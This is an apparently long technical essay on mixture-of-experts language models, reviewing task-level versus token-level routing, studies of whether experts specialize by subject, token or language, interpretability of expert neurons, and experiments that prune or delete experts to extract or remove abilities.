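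The gain in quality disappeared at a larger scale. With 128 experts per layer, 13 billion parameters and 204 language pairs, token-level routing averaged 28.4 BLEU. Two other versions kept token-level routing in the encoder but used task-level routing in the decoder. Routing by language pair scored 28.1, and routing by target language scored 27.8. The dense model scored 24.5. Task-level routing was still 2.6 times as fast as token-level routing, and a server had to load only 201 million of the decoder's 6.5 billion parameters for each task.

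The loss came from translation into English, where routing by target language scored 34.9, compared with 36.3 for routing by token. Target-language routing treats translation from all 102 other languages into English as one task, so all of it uses the same two decoder experts in each layer. The researchers suspected that training on one language helps more with the others when every language can use all the decoder's experts. Drexler similarly expected a chemistry module to benefit from what a mathematics module had learned.

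### Keeping one ability and deleting one ability

The extracted translator passes the use-alone test because it can translate text without the rest of the original model. It combines a few experts with a copy of the shared layers. The experts alone would not pass, because they can do nothing without those layers.

Token-level routing gives no such guarantee, but later researchers have extracted working translators from token-routed models too. In *Memory-efficient NLLB-200*, Koishekenov, Berard and Nikoulina (2022) measured which experts mattered most for each language in a 54.5-billion-parameter translation model and deleted the other 80%. Without retraining, the average score over 53 languages, on a measure similar to BLEU, fell only from 36.8 to 36.6. The experts that mattered differed partly by language, since keeping the same ones for every language lowered the score to 35.3, below that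 of a much smaller dense model.

Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026), in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, did something similar with general-purpose language models. Deleting half the experts in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B lowered an automatic quality score from 0.942 to 0.930. They chose which experts to delete using German, Japanese, Bengali and Egyptian Arabic, and the smaller model also translated Russian, Spanish and Mandarin well. Cutting down a general model in this way comes close to producing Drexler's translation service. But the researchers tested only translation, so the smaller model may still be able to do many other things.

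Extracting experts from a token-routed model is also less exact, because the router would sometimes have selected the missing experts. Koishekenov and colleagues found that some translations began correctly but continued with repetitions or slight inventions. Under task-level routing, the deleted experts would never have run on that task.

The removal test reverses the experiment by deleting French and checking whether everything else still works. None of these teams reported doing that. Martin and colleagues came closest when they deleted the experts that translation used most. Translation collapsed sooner than it did after random deletions, but they did not measure whether the model's other abilities survived.

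With task-level routing, an engineer can look up which experts French uses, but removing them may also harm other languages that share them. In the larger model of Kudugunta and colleagues, 103 target languages (including English) each used two of the 128 experts in a decoder layer, which makes 206 choices, so some languages had to share. Their plots show Urdu, Telugu and Tamil sharing an expert, while Spanish and Catalan, though closely related, had different ones. Deleting the experts for Urdu would probably have damaged Tamil as well.

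Removing a language's experts may work better in some layers than in others. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) found language-specific routing mainly in the late decoder layers of the model that Koishekenov and colleagues later pruned. The late encoder and early decoder layers treated languages much alike. Removing the French experts would still leave whatever the shared layers had learned about French. If an operator gave the router the Spanish label when the input asked for French, the Spanish experts might handle part of the request.

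### What the shared layers do to the other tests

Shared layers make it harder to replace experts independently. Another team could perhaps retrain the French experts while keeping the shared layers fixed, but translations for any other language that used those experts would change too. A change to the shared layers would alter the input to every expert, so the developers would have to retest all thirty translation directions and probably retrain the experts.

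An extracted translator comes closer to having its own specification, because it is labeled with its job and people can compare its output with good translations. The shared layers have no comparable job, so testing them means testing every task that depends on them.

Two extracted translators can run on different machines, each with its own documents, permissions and computing budget. This limits the information each receives in use, and a crash in one doesn't necessarily stop the other. But the shared layers were trained on texts in every language, and Drexler wanted to limit information in training as well. A fault in the 130 million shared parameters could also appear in every translator, just as a flaw in a base model can appear in every service built on it.

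### What routing by task costs

Translation suits task-level routing unusually well, because users have to name the target language anyway. *Eliciting and Understanding Cross-Task Skills with Task-Level Mixture-of-Experts* (2022) extended the method to a wider range of language tasks. Its models generalized better to new tasks, and their learned routes correlated strongly with the way people classify tasks.

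Requests to a general assistant usually arrive without a task label. *Faster, Smaller, and Smarter* (2025) gives this as one reason task-level routing is difficult to apply to live requests. Uneven demand is another. If most users want the same task, its experts process most of the tokens, and the router can spread the load only by sending some of those tokens to experts meant for other tasks.

Mixed requests fit task labels even less well. Suppose someone asks an assistant to translate a German contract, add up the payments in it and write a program that tracks them. A "translation" label would send the arithmetic and programming to the wrong experts. A broader label such as "office work" would need experts that can do all three, which loses most of the benefit of narrow experts. The developer could split the request into three, but another component would then have to interpret the whole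 request well enough to divide it and pass the results along. A token-routed model can change experts from one token to the next, so nobody has to decide where each task begins and ends. Mixtral and GPT-OSS-20B both work this way.

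## Which inputs go to which expert in trained language models

When a router gets no task labels, researchers can learn how it divides the work only by observing it after training. The simplest evidence is a routing record, a log of which experts ran on each token in each layer. Collecting one requires only running the model on some text. Researchers have done this for many models since 2024, and they disagree about whether any experts specialize in subjects. Much of the disagreement arises because they counted different things.

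### Subjects, words and grammar

When Jiang and colleagues released Mixtral, they checked whether its experts specialized in subjects such as mathematics, biology and philosophy. They ran the model on The Pile, a large collection of text that includes scientific papers, computer code and Wikipedia. In the first, sixteenth and last of the 32 layers, they measured the proportion of each source's tokens that went to each of the eight experts. To their surprise, the proportions were very similar for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a set of computer-generated mathematics problems differed slightly, probably because it contains little ordinary language.

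The router was more consistent about the form of the text. For example, it always sent indentation in code to the same experts. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share an expert. In the sixteenth layer, consecutive tokens had the same top-choice expert 24% to 28% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random choice. In the first layer, the figure was only about 14%.

*OpenMoE* (2024) reports a similar lack of subject experts in a model with 32 experts per layer, but a much stronger link between experts and individual tokens. The token "ed" went to the same few experts whether it ended "preferred" or was part of "led". One expert's most common tokens included "can", "will" and "would", and another's included "have", "has" and "had". Expert 21 seemed to specialise in code and mathematics because it received many equals signs and line breaks. Japanese and Korean text also went disproportionately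 to the same expert, but routing by token could explain that too, since different languages mostly use different tokens.

These preferences formed very early in training and persisted when the share of code in the training data was cut from 52% to 20%. Mixtral's experts did not specialize in particular tokens in the same way. *OpenMoE* attributes this to how Mistral AI probably built the model, by copying the feed-forward blocks of a trained dense model to make the experts. Experts that start as copies are less likely to become different from one another.

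The model in *OLMoE* (2024) has 64 experts per layer and runs eight of them on each token. The paper measures domain specialization by how often each expert receives tokens from a given source, and vocabulary specialization by how often it receives a particular token. It found more of both in this model than in Mixtral. Some experts received nearly all the occurrences of a token, or nearly none, especially in computer code and arXiv papers. Smaller experts can presumably specialize more because each handles only a small part of the text.

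*RouterInterp* (2026) repeated the Mixtral analysis on a newer model, using about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of The Pile, and found much the same result. The paper proposes that an expert may serve many small, unrelated topics. A hypothetical expert for drug names, chess notation and court citations would receive tokens from many sources, so it would look like a generalist on a chart of sources. The chart can therefore rule out experts that match The Pile's divisions, but not experts with narrow jobs.

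The pattern is clearer for grammar. *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (Antoine, Béchet and Langlais, 2024) studied six models on 5,000 English sentences. In Mixtral, the two experts that received the most tokens of a given part of speech handled 50% of them on average, against 25% if all the experts shared them evenly. Some excess is inevitable because the top two were chosen after the tokens were counted. But the researchers also trained a small classifier to guess a token's part of speech from its route alone, and it was right 75% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Looking up the most common part of speech for each word gives 91%, so the classifier may mostly have been recognizing words from their routes.

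Routing depends less on the token itself in deeper layers. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) compared routing for the word "apple" in an everyday text and a programming text. In the first layer of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, "apple" used many of the same experts in both texts, but the overlap shrank in later layers. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) found that token identity dominates in the input layers and that context matters most in the middle layers. *OpenMoE*, however, found no significant differences across layers, so it used the third MoE layer for most of its charts.

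### A standing committee

The strongest case against subject experts comes from Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine domains such as mathematics, chemistry, and business and law. For each domain they averaged the router's shares over all the questions and listed the experts with the highest averages, as many as the model runs on one token. They then compared the lists with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one:

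$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two lists of eight have $s$ experts in common, together they contain $16 - s$ different experts, so the index is $s/(16-s)$. An index of 0.87 therefore means the lists share about 7.4 experts. Two random lists of eight from a pool of 64 would share one expert on average, which gives an index of about 0.07.

| Model | Experts run per token | Mean Jaccard index | Experts in common | Expected by chance |
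|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 0.874 | 7.5 of 8 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.867 | 5.6 of 6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.867 | 7.4 of 8 | 0.5 |

Random lists are a weak comparison because a few frequently used experts would appear on every subject's list even if many others specialized. A better comparison would be between the lists for two random halves of the mathematics questions. If those two lists shared all eight experts, an overlap of 7.4 between mathematics and law would suggest a small but real difference.

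The researchers call the most stable of the shared experts a "standing committee". To qualify, an expert had to be on the lists of at least eight of the nine domains, and no other candidate could have both a better average rank and a steadier one. Committees had one to five members per layer and received up to 70.5% of the router's total weight. DeepSeek-V2-Lite had committees too, even though its two built-in shared experts should have left the others free to specialize.

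In two of the models, words such as "Which", "Suppose" and "the" repeatedly went to committee members, while technical terms were scattered over many other experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues concluded that the committee handles reasoning and syntax and the other experts handle specialized knowledge. Their conclusion about syntax fits the earlier studies, but the one about reasoning is more doubtful. "Which" and "Suppose" are also common words in exam questions, and a router that sorts by token would send them to the same experts in every subject.

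The paper also measures how unequally the router uses its experts with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all experts receive equal weight and approaches 1 when a few receive nearly all of it. Qwen3 had the highest value, which the researchers took as a sign that a few experts dominate more when the pool is larger. But if a layer always ran the same $k$ of its $N$ experts with equal weight, the coefficient would be $1 - k/N$, which is 0.875 for OLMoE, 0.906 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.938 for Qwen3. The reported averages are 0.896, 0.921 and 0.947, so Qwen3's higher value mostly reflects that it runs a smaller fraction of its experts. Still, the values could not be this high if different questions regularly used different experts.

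### Similar vectors, similar experts

A basic property of the router helps explain such overlaps. Since its scores come from multiplying a token's vector by its weights, two tokens with nearly the same vector get nearly the same scores. For vectors $x$ and $y$ and router weights $W$:

$$\|Wx - Wy\| \le \|W\|\,\|x - y\|$$

The left side is the difference between the two sets of scores. On the right, $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch any vector. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a tighter version that accounts for the directions in which a model's vectors vary, and they confirm the pattern in five models.

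Vectors that go to the same experts aren't always similar. Suppose a router has two experts and uses the first two numbers of a vector as their scores. The vectors (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 9) are far apart, but both give the scores 2 and 1. The paper's abstract describes similar vectors as "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but its experiments support only "sufficient", since very different vectors sometimes went to the same experts.

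On this account, experts seem to specialize in subjects because texts on different subjects produce different vectors. When the researchers compared 100 general web texts with 100 mathematical ones, pairs from different collections had less similar vectors than pairs from the same collection. If so, finding out what an expert specializes in would require knowing what makes vectors similar, which is an open problem even for dense models.

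Similarities in routing do not always reflect the subject of the text. Researchers recorded how three MoE models routed solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 different language models. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60% of the most-used experts, no more than one model's solutions to different problems did. The choice of experts therefore depended at least as much on which model wrote a solution as on which problem it solved.

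A load-balancing penalty can also make a router more sensitive to the differences between tokens. In GPT-OSS-20B, the vectors of the tokens in a text become more alike in deeper layers, which would tend to send them all to the same experts. The router learned to largely ignore the direction these vectors share. Routers in models trained without a balancing penalty did not. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) likewise found that a model can use its experts evenly overall and still route different domains differently.

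### The last token of the prompt

Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded routing only for the last token of each prompt, unless they state otherwise. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same word, such as "Answer:". If theirs did, the shared ending could have produced part of the overlap. In the early layers, where routing mostly depends on the token itself, identical last tokens would go to nearly the same experts whatever the question was about. In the late layers, the model is computing its next word, which is probably one of four letters in every subject.

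GPT-OSS-20B is an example of the second effect. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave it a difficult exam question and a Wikipedia passage about the history of Wimbledon. In the later layers, the model used nearly the same experts for both texts while reading them, and the patterns diverged only once it began writing its answer to the question. The overlap shrank without the chat template, the fixed text that normally surrounds a user's message. The researchers suspect that the late layers were already preparing the standard opening of the model's answers. They counted all the tokens in each text, so averaging over a whole prompt would not necessarily remove the problem.

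A shared ending is less likely to explain the overlap in the middle layers, where context matters more, although the multiple-choice format is part of that context. Asking the same questions with different endings would help show whether the shared ending causes the overlap.

In their one check on other text, Wang, Xu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web texts in ten languages, grouped into four sets of languages, and again found committees of one to four experts. Across the 14 layers reported for both kinds of text, only 8 of the 28 members found with web text were also members in the same layer for the exam questions. Chance would give about one, so the two sets of committees are related, but most members change with the kind of text.

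Membership also depended on how many experts the router could use per token. In OLMoE, only 39% of the original members remained when the limit was six experts instead of eight, and fewer than 30% remained when it was 12 or 16.

In the study's one intervention, the researchers blocked the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 19%, depending on the layer, and the share of questions left unanswered rose from 3% to at least 33%. The committee clearly matters for answering these questions, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically block other experts for comparison, so removing any experts with that much weight might do similar damage.

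### Experts for mathematics and experts for languages

Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, answer their question with a yes for all ten models they tested. They first estimated which tokens in a set of mathematics questions mattered most to the model's predictions. They then gave each expert a score:

$$g = P(\text{expert runs}) \times \big[P(\text{token matters}) - P(\text{token does not matter})\big]$$

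The probabilities in brackets are for the tokens that the expert processes. The researchers tripled the router's weight for the highest-scoring expert and tested each model on a sample of mathematics questions. All ten models improved, by 3% to 45%.

This suggests that the experts were useful for mathematics, but not that they were specific to it, because the formula does not include any other subject. Suppose one expert runs on 50% of the tokens in mathematics questions, and 70% of those tokens matter. Its score is 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 0.2. Another expert runs on only 10% of the tokens, of which 90% matter, and scores 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.08. The first expert scores higher even if it runs just as often on history questions, so a member of the standing committee could qualify as a mathematics expert.

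The existence test compared each modified model only with the original. Tripling the weight of a random expert, or testing the mathematics expert on history, would have been more informative. The biology results are also odd for a method that ranks experts by how specific they are. In GPT-OSS-20B, boosting the top 5 or top 10 experts lowered accuracy from 76.4% to about 73%, but boosting the top 20 raised it to 78.7%.

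Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, give better evidence of specialization because they compared each kind of text with a baseline. They used the same passages in English and 12 other languages, so the subject matter was identical. They also averaged routing over all the tokens, because they had found that it varies a lot from one token to the next. In general, routing for the other languages differed most from English in the first and last layers, and they shared more experts with English in the middle layers. Qwen3 showed this pattern most clearly, while most languages did not follow it in OLMoE, a model trained for English.

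The better a model understood a language, the more its routing in the middle layers resembled its routing for English. By contrast, routing for mathematical and medical texts differed most from routing for general text in the middle layers, though this pattern was weaker. Experts in these layers may therefore be shared across languages but still favour particular subjects. Sharing across languages would fit Martin and colleagues' finding that a set of experts chosen with four languages also worked for others.

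To identify specialized experts, Bandarkar and colleagues took the share of mathematical or medical tokens on which each expert ran and subtracted the share of general tokens on which it ran. The difference was close to zero for most experts, but a small minority ran far more often on the specialized texts. The models they studied included Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the three in which Wang, Xu and colleagues had found the standing committee.

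### How the same record can support both answers

A hypothetical layer with four experts, two of which run on each token, shows how both findings can be true. The table gives the percentage of tokens on which each expert runs.

| Expert | Mathematics | Law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| B | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| C | 25% | 5% | 20 points |
| D | 5% | 25% | −20 points |

Experts A and B are the two most used in both subjects, so comparing the top two gives a Jaccard index of 1. But expert C runs five times as often on mathematics as on law, so subtracting one column from the other identifies it as a mathematics expert. The layer hardly specializes when judged by where most of the computation takes place, but a search for any specialized experts would find two of the four.

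The results also depend on which tokens the researchers record. Suppose expert C runs mainly on equations. If every question ends with "Answer:" and the researchers record only that token, expert C may never appear in their data, but if they record only the equations, it may seem to process most of the model's input.

How specialized a router looks also depends on how researchers divide the text. A router that sends every equals sign to the same expert can look unspecialized when they compare biology with philosophy, modestly specialized when they compare prose with mathematics, and almost perfectly specialized when they look at individual tokens. The evidence is strongest for specialization by token, part of speech and language. Some experts favour particular subjects, but there is little sign that models have a self-contained group of experts for each subject.

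### Why routing records cannot settle the six tests

A routing record measures how specialized experts are, but not whether they can be separated. It cannot settle the removal test because it does not show whether other experts could have processed the same tokens. It also provides no evidence about using an expert alone or replacing it with one from elsewhere, because it is recorded while all the original parts are working together.

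To specify an expert, one would need to know what it should do with its tokens as well as which tokens it receives. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts that perform narrow operations, such as closing brackets in mathematical typesetting, on texts about any subject. Such experts look like generalists if one examines only their inputs.

A record also gives the number of tokens an expert processed but not what their vectors contained, so it cannot show whether the limited-information test is met. But Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite security research in which the choice of experts revealed parts of users' queries, so an outsider who could see only which experts ran might learn something about a private conversation.

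On limited authority, a routing record shows only how much of the computing budget each expert used.

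## What single experts compute, and what is lost when they are deleted

To find out what an expert does with its tokens, researchers have to look at the numbers it computes, or delete it and check what the model can no longer do.

An expert's output is a sum over its neurons, the intermediate units between its input and its output:

$$E(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, w_i$$

Here $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$, a single number that depends on the input vector $x$, and $w_i$ is that neuron's fixed vector, learned in training. An expert in OLMoE has 1,024 neurons, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 768.

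### Neurons that respond to one concept

In dense networks, one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes its activation hard to interpret. *The Expert Strikes Back* tests whether neurons inside experts are easier to interpret. It covers 12 models and 58 concepts, such as parts of speech, elements of computer code and commands in LaTeX, a typesetting language. For each concept, the researchers collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept, and found the neurons whose activations differed most between examples and non-examples. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the concept from the top one, two, four and so on up to 64 of these neurons. If a probe works with only one neuron, that neuron is more or less dedicated to the concept.

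One neuron was often enough in MoE models, while dense models usually needed more. OLMoE outperformed a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many parameters per token. Neurons were also cleaner in models that run a smaller fraction of their experts. Qwen3, which runs a sixteenth of its experts, scored higher than Mixtral, which runs a quarter.

However, the comparison favours MoE models in two ways. For each concept, the researchers kept the best score from any layer and, in MoE models, from any expert. OLMoE has 1,024 experts, so it had many more chances at a good score than a dense model with one block per layer. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. As they acknowledge, the router had already filtered the tokens, which may have left the neuron with an easier distinction to make.

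### Labels for whole experts

The researchers then tried to describe entire experts. For each expert, they found the 20 passages in which it changed the residual stream most, measured as the router's share multiplied by the length of the expert's output vector. They gave Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, these passages and the tokens that the expert made more likely, and had it write a one-sentence label. They then gave the same model the label and 20 other passages, and asked it to pick out the 10 in which the expert was active.

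The study covers every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of Qwen3 and ERNIE-4.5. Most labels scored above 0.8, where 1 means Gemini sorted all the passages correctly. The table gives some of the labels in simplified form.

| Expert | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1 | Endings of chemical and biological terms | active on "amine" in "glutamine" |
| OLMoE, layer 4 | Patents and legal citations | promotes "inventor" |
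| OLMoE, layer 14 | Rules of role-playing games | links "DR" with "Damage Reduction" |
| OLMoE, layer 15 | Closing LaTeX expressions | promotes closing brackets |
| ERNIE, layer 15 | Joining words | active on "and" in "boots and the like" |
| Qwen3, layer 44 | Iranian provinces, counties and districts | promotes place names |

The paper concludes that experts perform narrow operations, such as closing brackets, and do not cover whole subjects. However, the researchers admit that the patent expert comes close to being a subject expert.

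To test whether the labels predict behaviour, the researchers took 30 OLMoE experts and generated 20 new sentences for each from its label alone. Every sentence had a trigger word, on which the expert should run, and a target word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the second "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. They then ranked all 64 experts in the layer by how much each directly raised the target word's score. In most cases the labelled expert came first or at least in the top eight.

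A place in the top eight is weak evidence because OLMoE runs only eight experts per token and the others contribute nothing, so any expert that ran and helped the target at all would qualify. On sentences written for other experts, the labeled expert was idle 80% of the time, less than the 87.5% expected for an expert chosen at random. The useful result is that labeled experts ran consistently on their own sentences but only about a fifth of the time on the others.

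This test measures what an expert contributes while the whole model is running, but another expert might promote "room" just as well if the first one were missing. The researchers recommend treating labels as tentative and checking them by switching the expert off (ablation).

### Ten clusters or five thousand

The same paper also measures specialization without labels. The researchers grouped the vocabulary into clusters of tokens with similar vectors, using between 10 and 5,000 clusters. A small number of clusters gives broad topics such as biology, and a large number gives narrow ones such as bees and honey. They then compared the clusters that an expert promotes, $P$, with the average for its layer, $Q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

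$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c P_c \log_2 \frac{P_c}{M_c} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c Q_c \log_2 \frac{Q_c}{M_c}, \qquad M_c = \frac{P_c + Q_c}{2}$$

The score is 0 if the expert matches the average and 1 if the two share no clusters. In the late layers of OLMoE, scores were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. A hypothetical expert that closes brackets illustrates why.

| Tokens promoted | Layer average | Expert |
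|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets | 25% | 50% |
| Other symbols | 25% | 0% |
| Animal words | 25% | 25% |
| Food words | 25% | 25% |

With two broad clusters, symbols and words, the score is 0 because the expert and the layer average both split 50:50 between them. The score rises to 0.16 with all four clusters because the expert promotes one kind of symbol at the expense of the other.

But merging clusters can never increase the divergence. If the narrow clusters fit inside the broad ones, every expert must score at least as high with 5,000 clusters as with 10. A large gap shows that experts have strong preferences within broad topics, but an expert on the Java programming language would have them too. The gap alone therefore can't show whether an expert performs a narrow operation or covers a narrow subject.

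### Java and front-end web code

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, object that someone still has to choose the number of clusters. They instead used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's output as a combination of a few features from a very large set, in this case about a million for each layer they studied. One feature was active only at the "<=" sign in a binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list.

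An MoE layer adds up the outputs of its experts, so the activation of a feature can be divided exactly among them:

$$f_i = b_i + \sum_j g_j\,(v_i \cdot u_j)$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ when it is active, $g_j$ is the router's share for expert $j$, and $u_j$ is that expert's output. The autoencoder learns the vector $v_i$ and the constant $b_i$. Zhuo and colleagues averaged the positive contributions over 1.5 billion tokens and counted an expert as dominating a feature if it supplied at least a fifth of the total.

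In the three Qwen3 layers examined, 57% to 62% of features had exactly one dominating expert, so a single expert often accounts for a feature even though eight run on each token. GPT-5.5 then described up to 2,000 features for each expert in layer 30 and judged whether each feature belonged to a given theme.

| Expert in layer 30 | Theme | Share of its features | Share among other experts' features |
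|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

These experts cover subfields narrower than "code" or "mathematics" but broader than a single task such as closing a bracket. The number of experts per subject varied widely. When GPT-5.5 sorted the 128 experts by label, it put 28 under computing and 20 under mathematics and reasoning, while art appeared in only one label. Another 21 dealt with the form of the text, such as punctuation and document structure.

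Some experts had no single theme. The label for expert 72 was "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", which supports the suggestion in *RouterInterp* that an expert may serve several unrelated topics.

The percentages count each feature once, however often it is active. An expert might dominate thousands of rare Java features and still spend most of its computation on common words. Expert 72 is an example. When the researchers weighted its tokens by the router's shares, the words that stood out were "the", "and" and "of". An expert that looks like a specialist in a list of features can therefore look like a generalist in a routing record. The study covers only one model, and Zhuo and colleagues did not delete any experts. They propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that deleting one would mainly affect the features it dominates.

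### Important neurons in shared experts

The dispute over routing records may also depend on treating the expert as the natural unit. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked at single neurons in six models. They scored the importance of neuron $i$ for a set of texts by how much it added to the layer's output over all the tokens:

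$$I_i = \|w_i\| \sqrt{\sum_t \big(p_t\, a_i(t)\big)^2}$$

Here $p_t$ is the router's share for the neuron's expert on token $t$, or 0 if the expert did not run.

The texts came in nine groups covering chat, code, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, mostly with separate groups for free text and multiple-choice questions. For each group, the researchers took the most important 6.25% of neurons in every layer. Two samples from the same group shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, depending on the model, while samples from different groups shared only 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

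The groups of neurons depend on a text's format as well as its subject. The groups for free text and for multiple-choice questions on the same subject overlapped by an average of only 35% over several selection sizes. Format probably also affected the results of some of the routing studies.

These neurons were concentrated in certain experts but did not fill them. In Qwen3, for example, the experts with an unusually large share of a group's own neurons made up 16% of the experts in a layer on average. They received 40% of the routing for that group and 14% for the other groups, which is close to the 16% they would have received if the router had spread tokens evenly.

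This could explain why researchers reached opposite conclusions from routing. An expert with many code neurons tends to receive more code, so comparing subjects shows a preference. The same expert also contains neurons that matter for medicine or chat, so a chart of all its tokens shows no clear boundary. Which neurons matter depends on both the token and its context. When Zhou and colleagues counted only the 6 to 11 tokens that occurred in every sample, the overlap between groups rose (from 24% to 48% in OLMoE), but the difference between same-group and cross-group overlap was still 74% to 91% of its original size.

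Part of the link between neurons and routing follows from the formula for importance. A neuron accumulates importance whenever its expert runs, so an expert that receives more code will tend to have more important code neurons. Correcting for the number of tokens each expert received lowered the correlation between an expert's neurons and its routing preferences from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38. The explanation still holds, but the relationship is fairly weak.

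### Keeping half the experts

Most researchers who delete experts from ordinary models want to save memory. In *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025), Dong, Peng and colleagues deleted experts from two very large models, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3-0324, which have 256 experts per layer besides the shared ones. Their method, EASY-EP, needs only 25 example questions from a domain and the model's own answers. It scores an expert highly if the expert's output is large on tokens whose vectors the layer changes a lot. The researchers kept the highest-scoring experts and deleted the others without retraining.

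The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science, medicine, finance and operating a computer.

| Experts kept | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-0324 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 67.2 | 54.1 |
| Half, chosen for each domain | 66.6 | 54.1 |
| Half, chosen for all domains together | 61.5 | 54.9 |
| A quarter, chosen for each domain | 45.2 | 49.2 |
| Half, chosen at random | 17.4 | 21.8 |

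The scores in the "chosen for each domain" rows come from several specialized models, each tested on its own domain. With a quarter of its experts, DeepSeek-R1 kept most of its ability in mathematics (72.8 on a 2024 competition, against 77.1 for the full model) and science (67.5 against 70.9), but its score on a medical exam fell from 92.7 to 26.6.

Dong and colleagues also tested three of the half-size versions of DeepSeek-R1 on other domains.

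| Half of the experts chosen for | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Medicine | Finance | Operating a computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (full model) | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 82.1 | 40.5 |
| Mathematics | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 46.4 | 58.2 | 3.5 |
| Coding | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 41.8 | 53.0 | 16.0 |
| Science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 | 75.9 | 57.5 | 4.2 |

The mathematics model is good at mathematics and much worse at everything else, but it keeps nearly three quarters of the full model's coding score. A developer who wanted a service with only one ability would have to remove the others some other way.

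In another experiment, which is closer to the removal test, the researchers took each of mathematics, coding and science and deleted the experts that ranked in the top 128 for that domain but for neither of the other two.

| Experts deleted | Mathematics | Science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| Mathematics only | 67.3 | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Coding only | 78.7 | 71.7 | 55.7 |
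| Science only | 79.3 | 59.1 | 61.1 |

Deleting the experts lowered scores mainly in the intended domain, which is good evidence that these experts are specialized. Small changes in other domains may be noise. The removal test also requires the ability to disappear, but the model kept 83% to 88% of its score in the domain whose experts were deleted. Experts that several domains use, together with the shared layers, were enough to produce most of the original score.

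One reason for this resilience may be that many of the experts running on a token add little. In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) restricted DeepSeekMoE to the router's first choice from its usual six experts, alongside the shared ones, and perplexity rose by only about 5%. The other experts can still matter, because a different one may rank first on the next token.

### Deleting neurons across experts

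Zhou and colleagues deleted neurons instead of whole experts. When they removed the 10% of neurons most important for code, all six models scored at most 0.4% on two programming benchmarks. When they removed the 10% most important for mathematics, the models scored at most 1.1% on school mathematics problems and 7.6% on harder ones. Deleting the same number of neurons at random lowered scores by at most 16 points on any task, so the choice of neurons mattered far more than the number.

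These results don't establish a clean removal, because the researchers tested each damaged model only on tasks from the domain they had targeted. The deleted sets included neurons that other domains use. At a selection of 12.5%, on average, at least three quarters of each group's neurons also belonged to another group's set. The reported scores therefore cannot rule out general damage, since a model that can no longer write a coherent paragraph will also fail to write a program.

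For compression, they did the opposite and deleted the neurons that mattered least across eleven domains. They tested the smaller models on 13 tasks from several domains, so these results do show how well the models kept a range of abilities. The table gives the percentage of original performance the models kept under one of the two methods of combining the domains.

| Model | A quarter of expert neurons deleted | Half deleted |
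|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 92.6% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 96.8% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 97.6% | 83.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 91.1% | 66.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 93.9% | 88.5% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 95.3% | 83.4% |

Deleting whole experts sometimes worked better than deleting neurons. When Qwen3 was cut to half its size, it kept 76.7% of its performance with REAP, an earlier method that removes whole experts, and 61.0% with neuron deletion.

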